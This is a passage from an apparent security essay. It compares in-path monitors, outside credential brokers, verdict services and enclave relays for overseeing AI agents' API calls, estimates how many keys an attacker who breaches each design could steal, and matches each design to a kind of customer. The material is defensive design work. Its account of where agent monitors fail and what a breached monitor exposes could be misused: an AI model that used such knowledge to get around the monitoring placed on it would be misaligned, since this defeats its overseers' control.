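The thief gets 120 keys from the in-path monitor because only the keys in use pass through it, while the outside broker stores all 200. The difference is larger in a short break-in. An average of 12 calls pass through the in-path monitor in one minute, exposing at most 12 keys, but a thief inside the broker might copy all 200 in that time.

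As in the earlier refund example, ten-minute tokens help mainly after the thief leaves the monitor. They also save the company from replacing permanent keys. At 15 minutes per key, replacing all 200 would take 50 hours. The company might have to replace them all even after a breach of the in-path monitor, unless its own records showed which 120 were in use.

With an outside broker, the company gets these benefits only if it keeps the long-lived refresh tokens itself.

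None of this reduces the content exposed. A vendor that also kept 30 days of records would expose another 518,400 calls. How long the vendor keeps records can therefore affect content exposure more than the choice among the designs other than the enclave.

The zeros also depend on keeping secrets out of the text. If one call in a hundred contained a different working secret, a thief inside the verdict service would collect about 170 in a day. The one-in-a-hundred rate is hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues' decoy relays did receive credentials this way.

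### Which design fits which customer

A verdict service is the best choice when a server that the customer controls already makes the calls and a short description of each call is enough to judge it. The refund agent meets both conditions if the shop moves the key out of the agent program and onto its server. The shop should set the service to fail closed for refunds, and send customers' messages only if the checks need them.

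An in-path monitor is more useful for coding agents, which contact many sites and run programs that won't request a verdict before acting. Preferably, the customer should run the monitor on its own machines, as with Pipelock. If an outside company runs it, the agents should use short-lived or sender-constrained tokens. An outside in-path monitor is hard to justify with permanent keys, because a thief can copy the keys in use and the customer still has to protect its own copies.

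Placing the monitor in front of a customer-run broker protects keys best when agents read untrusted text and can also move money or change important systems. This design requires staff who can update the broker and respond when it fails. The customer also has to write rules that limit what a breached monitor can send through the broker.

An outside broker can be the better choice for a small team that would otherwise leave keys in configuration files. Auth0, which sells a hosted alternative, rates storing tokens in one's own database as high risk, because a single breach exposes all of them and missed renewals can stop agents mid-task. A breach of a hosted vault can also expose many tokens at once, but the provider handles renewals, which helps a team without security staff.

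Before choosing an outside broker, the team should check whether a broker on its own computer, such as the one in Docker Sandboxes, would be enough. If not, the company that already hosts its agents is usually a better choice than a new one. The team should then:

- delete its other copies of the keys
- give each key the narrowest permissions the service offers
- set spending limits at the service where possible
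- make sure it can cancel keys there without the broker's help.

If it also wants an outside monitor, it can buy a verdict service from a different company, so no single vendor both approves a call and holds the key.

An enclave relay suits a customer that needs an intermediary to deliver messages but not to evaluate them, especially when the operator is little known. The customer can also check for bad refunds by combining the relay with any of the other designs.
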